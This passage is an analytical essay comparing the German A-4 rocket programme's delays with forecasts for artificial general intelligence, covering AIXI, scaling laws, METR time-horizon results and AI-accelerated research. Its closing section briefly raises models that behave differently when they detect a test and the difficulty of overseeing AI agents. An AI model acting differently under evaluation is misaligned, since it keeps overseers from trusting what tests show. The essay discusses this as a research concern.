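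There were also accidents that no ministry could have prevented. Explosions on the test stands interrupted the work in the winter of 1941–42, when Dornberger had promised a launch and was writing angry letters to his engineers. In March 1942 the first rocket meant for flight was lost in a ground test. Dornberger later said that his group had begun with "the courage of the innocent and the dumb", and would have stopped at once if it had known how much work lay ahead.

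The programme lost some time through its own choices. Dornberger says that until late autumn 1939 his group expected to develop the rocket without help from universities or industry, partly because of secrecy and partly because he had found no competent company that was interested. After war broke out, he gave universities, research institutes and companies a list of about a hundred specific problems. Many of the universities and institutes were facing closure, so they had a strong incentive to take part. He called the response overwhelming and said it led to major progress.

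This suggests that more open collaboration in 1936 might have saved time, but Dornberger exaggerates how isolated the group had been. Von Braun had approached KSB about pumps in 1935, Schlick had been making fuel sprays since 1937, and Kreiselgeräte had supplied gyroscopes for the A-3. The universities contributed most to scientific or mathematical problems such as guidance, but they could not have replaced years of firing engines on a stand.

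Staff shortages also slowed the work. Dornberger got several thousand soldiers with engineering backgrounds released from the front, and called them the backbone of Peenemünde. Neufeld dates the unit they joined to the autumn of 1941, less than a year before the first A-4 flew, and says it largely ended the shortage of engineers and craftsmen. Forming the unit earlier might have helped, especially in the workshops. But even if the priority struggles and staff shortages together added a whole year, the large rocket would still have taken five and a half years without them.

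Neufeld and Dornberger disagree less about the cause of the delay than they seem to. Dornberger's point about sponsors is strongest for the years before 1932, when there was hardly any money, while Neufeld's evidence concerns the years after 1939, when there was a great deal. Their main disagreement is over the war years, for which Neufeld's documents are better evidence than Dornberger's memory.

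### A theory that few people read

Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry* says that language and other problems kept Tsiolkovskiy's ideas from the West until the mid-1920s. That covers about 20 of the 29 years between his paper and the army's first firing, so the paper can't have helped Western engineers for most of that time. Oberth's book had a much quicker effect. Winter calls it a pivotal factor in starting the international space travel movement, and Becker's office took up rockets six years after it appeared.

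Obscurity therefore plausibly explains why a rocket movement did not begin in Germany before 1923, but it explains less convincingly why nobody built a long-range rocket. Goddard had worked out the theory for himself by 1913 and was a skilled experimenter, yet by 1941 his rockets had climbed less than two miles. Not knowing Tsiolkovskiy's work hardly held him back, because the rocket equation takes only a few lines to derive. Dornberger's group worked out the main figures for the A-4 in a few days.

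Theory drew people to rocketry more than it taught them how to build rockets. When the army searched the literature, it found a few books, some articles and no usable technical data. The engineers lacked information about how to build chambers, pumps and controls, and Goddard, the one person who had much of it, kept it to himself. Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man* judges that his insularity sharply limited his experimental success and his contribution to technology. Neufeld describes Goddard's influence on the German programme as nil.

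If Goddard had published full reports in the 1920s, other experimenters could have avoided repeating some of his work. The reports might not have saved the Germans much work, because they had to build far larger chambers and pumps than his, and they arrived independently at several of the same solutions, including film cooling and vanes in the exhaust. Dornberger thought that any skilled group with the same task and conditions would have reached the same solutions. That is a large claim, but it has some support, since several groups invented the cooling jacket separately.

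### Goddard, the Soviet Union, Caltech and the copies

Until 1935 Goddard was not far behind the German army. The A-2 had risen about a mile and a half in December 1934, and his rocket reached nearly the same height the following May. Then the army's resources grew enormously while his did not. Smithsonian magazine gives his highest flight as about 9,000 feet, in March 1937, while the A-5 had reached 7.5 miles by 1941 with more than three times the thrust of his strongest engine. In 1940 Dornberger estimated that Goddard had been about two years behind in 1938, which Neufeld considers not much of an exaggeration. The timing supports the view that money determined the delay, but Goddard also worked in secret and with few specialists, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small budget from that of working almost alone.

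The Soviet Union had a state sponsor for rocketry nearly as early as Germany. Winter says that the army's high command, through Marshal Tukhachevsky, directed and paid for the work after a brief civilian period. Soviet engineers flew a rocket on liquid oxygen and alcohol in 1933 and a successful sounding rocket, which carries instruments into the upper air, in 1936. In Stalin's purges, Tukhachevsky was shot in 1937 and the director of the rocket institute in 1938, the year police also arrested two of its best engineers, Valentin Glushko and Sergei Korolev. State money alone was evidently not enough, because a programme needs its experts for a decade and the Soviet one lost them after about five years. Its rockets were also much smaller than the A-4, so it might not have matched the Germans even without the purges.

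Graduate student Frank Malina and a few friends at the California Institute of Technology began firing small motors in 1936, the year of Dornberger's specification. Their first substantial outside support came in 1939, when the National Academy of Sciences gave them $1,000 and then $10,000 to study rockets that would help aircraft take off. In October 1945 the group's WAC Corporal rocket climbed to about 70 km. This was an achievement, but the rocket had no pumps or guidance, and its engine had about 1,500 lb of thrust, less than a thirtieth of the A-4's. The group had done nine years of good work, with modest support and a different goal, without tackling most of the problems of a long-range rocket.

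The post-war copies show how much time a finished design could save. According to Weapons and Warfare, American troops took 14 tons of Peenemünde's documents out of a mine in May 1945, and the Soviet team that went to Peenemünde, which included Korolev, found little of use. Soviet engineers still had captured parts and the help of German specialists. The Soviet government ordered work on long-range rockets in May 1946, and the R-1, a copy of the A-4 built from Soviet materials, first flew successfully in October 1948.

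The Soviet copy took about two and a half years, compared with six and a half for the German original. The four-year difference is a rough estimate of how long the Germans took to find out what to build, including the A-3's failures and the long search for good fuel sprays. It is probably too low, because the Soviet engineers worked in a country that the war had devastated and had to adapt the design to different metals. The remaining two and a half years were spent manufacturing and testing a large rocket with a proven design.

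## Whether theories of artificial general intelligence leave out the hard engineering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The history of the A-4 suggests an argument about when such a system might arrive:

1. Rocket theory was right early. The equation that Tsiolkovskiy published in 1903 still gives a rocket's ideal speed.
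2. The theory left the hardest engineering unspecified.
3. Theories of general intelligence stand in the same relation to working AI systems.
4. So people should expect a long delay between the theory and AGI.

The history of rocketry supports the first two premises fairly well, although the theorists had named many solutions that they never calculated. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the missing engineering caused the delay, when a lack of money explains much of it. The claim about theories of intelligence also needs testing, because whether it holds depends on the theory.

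### What earlier writers used the comparison for

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is the best-known comparison between AI and rockets. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. His characters live in a world where engineers have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One of them, Beth, wants to reach the Moon and explains that nobody knows where to point the rocket. So she studies simpler cases, such as how to fire a cannonball so that it orbits the Earth.

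Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* to explain why MIRI spent its time on abstract mathematics. He used it to illustrate a kind of difficulty and did not estimate how many years overcoming it would take. An earlier MIRI essay, on the Future of Life Institute's website, made a similar point by separating the work of reaching escape velocity from that of arriving at the right place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz borrowed Yudkowsky's title for *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (2023), about how people had talked past one another after a SpaceX rocket blew up.

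In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky used rockets as an analogy again, this time to argue that alignment would probably be hard. He said that someone building a first rocket will be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. The A-4's history gives a little more reason for optimism, because experts had wrongly concluded that a liquid-fuel rocket could not lift itself and that a finned body could not fly stably faster than sound.

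None of these writers used rockets to forecast when AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky's dialogue would be a poor basis for such a forecast, because its world has working machines but no theory, the reverse of the German army's position in 1932.

### An ideal agent that no computer can run

In 2000, the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a complete mathematical definition of general intelligence. An agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent does not know how the environment works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far.

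A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count most. A plan, π, is a rule for choosing actions in response to whatever happens. If R(π, q) is the total future reward the plan would earn in the environment q, the plan's value is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q)

where the sum covers all the programs that fit the agent's experience. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value.

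No computer can carry out this calculation, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually reproduce the agent's experience and which will run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each one t steps. Choosing one action then takes time proportional to t × 2^l. There are roughly 10^301 programs that are 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence of plain text. A machine trying a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

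In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a rough approximation that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. They replaced the set of all programs with a narrow family of predictors and sampled possible futures instead of working through every one.

The rocket equation was far more useful to a designer than AIXI is. Dornberger's group used it to work out the A-4's main figures within days. AIXI is more like a theory that defines the best rocket as the one, out of all possible designs, that flies farthest. Nobody can use AIXI to calculate how capable a system would be with a given budget, computer chip and collection of text.

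AIXI is also less secure as a theory. Its weights depend on the programs' language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can behave terribly with a badly chosen language. For example, it may never explore because it gives great weight to the possibility that any change in its behavior leads to disaster.

Still, Hutter identified an important ingredient. AIXI learns by finding short programs that reproduce a long record, which is a form of data compression. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Like Tsiolkovskiy with his cooling jacket, Hutter named the solution but did not size it. AIXI therefore fits the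 analogy in part, though it left out nearly everything about how to build a working system.

### Scaling laws and the missing step to abilities

Scaling laws are much more practical. A language model predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as the model, the training text and the computing power grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted this formula:

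L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable values and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

Like the rocket equation, this formula lets an engineer calculate a result from a design before building anything, and it shows that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. But the rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum and holds for any propellant, whereas Hoffmann's team fitted their constants to several hundred training runs, and those constants change with better data or a better training method. McCandlish, who is now at Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models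 the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's data. He added that outsiders often assume a much higher figure.

The bigger gap is between a model's loss and what the model can do. A rocket designer can calculate speed from the mass ratio, and then range from speed, but there is no formula for deriving a list of a model's abilities from its loss.

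A small drop in a language model's loss can accompany a large gain in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for two models, a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values come from a different set of text than Chinchilla's, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. If OpenAI used natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%. A mathematician could not have predicted the later model's results from that increase.

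*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but that range does not show what they will be.

Loss also leaves out much of how engineers now improve their models. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. His examples, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, compare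 loss with Anthropic's overall index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
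| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest listed loss but scored 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. If rockets worked this way, two rockets with the same exhaust velocity and mass ratio could reach very different speeds.

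A rocket's speed is measured in metres per second, and each extra metre per second is the same increase in speed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale with equal units like this. A higher score on the index usually means a better model, but a ten-point gain in one part of its range may represent a much larger improvement than a ten-point gain in another.

So scaling laws have a stronger claim than AIXI to be a theory that engineers can use, but they only describe how well a model predicts its data. They don't specify what would count as AGI. The rocket equation gave the A-4's designers a speed to aim for, whereas no known value of the loss marks the point at which a system becomes general.

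### What AI could do by late 2026

Researchers have therefore had to measure abilities directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the "time horizon" defined by Kwa, West and colleagues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

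In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

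These multiples are unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because the later doublings were harder than some of the early ones, the recent progress is more impressive than the multiples alone would make it seem.

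Other measures also show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason step by step. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, in a little over five months. However, the test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the faster decline comes partly from how loss was measured.

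Simple extrapolation has a reasonable record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She extended the past trend in measured performance and did not need AIXI or a scaling law. Two months later a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

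### Working systems first, and plenty of money

Rocket theory was in print for decades before anyone built a long-range rocket. AI developed in nearly the opposite order. Kaplan and his colleagues found the scaling laws of 2020 by measuring language models that already worked, and engineers still have no theory that explains why those models acquire particular abilities. The argument from rockets depends on a finished theory existing before the machine, but AI's best theories either came from studying existing machines or had little to do with building them.

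Unlike rockets, AI systems also help to build their successors. METR spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better ones.) METR concluded that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

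Outsiders can't fully check that result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But even the low end of the range would mean that AI was speeding up its own development.

The other large difference is money, which the rocket pioneers had very little of. Google bought DeepMind for hundreds of millions of dollars in 2014, and Microsoft invested a billion in OpenAI in 2019. By November 2026, Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the offering a blockbuster.

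This greatly affects the date that the analogy gives. Adding the rocket delay of 19 to 39 years to AIXI's publication in 2000 gives 2019 to 2039, and adding it to the scaling laws of 2020 gives 2039 to 2059. But the German army needed only ten years to get from its first liquid-fuel engine test to a successful A-4. Adding ten years to the date of DeepMind's purchase gives 2024, and adding ten years to the date of Microsoft's investment gives 2029.

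| Start of the count in AI | Matching delay for rockets | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, 2000 | 19 to 39 years from published theory | 2019 to 2039 |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | 19 to 39 years from published theory | 2039 to 2059 |
| Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | 10 years of state funding | 2024 |
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI, 2019 | 10 years of state funding | 2029 |

The dates span forty years, so none of them is a reliable forecast. But if a lack of money explains most of the rocket delay, the last two rows are the better match, and the analogy supports a short wait for AGI. To argue for a long wait from the A-4, one would have to show that AI still faces engineering problems that money cannot solve quickly.

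### Whether reliability is the missing engineering

Reliability is a serious candidate for an engineering problem that theories of artificial general intelligence leave out. A 50% time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a person. The A-4 rocket similarly flew its full range long before it reliably arrived intact, because of faults that nobody had foreseen.

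A model's horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If a model has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of a task and completes half of all 27-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks that take just under 9 hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes. Real failures are not so evenly spread, but the calculation shows why a model with an impressive horizon may be only modestly useful.

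Evidence from inside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the tests.

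Part of that gap may come from differences in how each company defined and timed its tasks. If real work followed the benchmarks at the same pace, with one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of only about 18 months. That is slightly less than the 23 months between the A-4's first success and its entry into service. Naam's stronger point is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If the gap keeps widening, the lag will grow too, but a few months of data can't show whether that will happen.

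Models also do worse when a computer can't check the answer. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the result immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Similarly, the A-4's engineers could measure how far each rocket flew over the sea but missed the bursts that happened out of sight.

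AI engineers can test more easily than Dornberger's group could. Every A-4 flight destroyed the rocket and most of the evidence, while an AI company can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and keep a full record. That should make ordinary unreliability quicker to fix, but it helps less with behaviour that appears only in real use, or with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

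Control may be the harder part, and it is the one Yudkowsky had in mind. According to oaoage, Kaplan writes that there is still no solid science of alignment. He also warns that a limit based on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how well people oversee its AI agents and how much of its research AI performs. These figures can show whether oversight is keeping up, but not how to build a system that needs less of it.

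Unsolved problems with reliability or control might not delay AGI, but they could lengthen the time between the first general system and one that people can safely rely on. The German army began firing A-4s at cities while the rockets were still bursting in the air, and companies already sell AI models whose failures they cannot fully predict.
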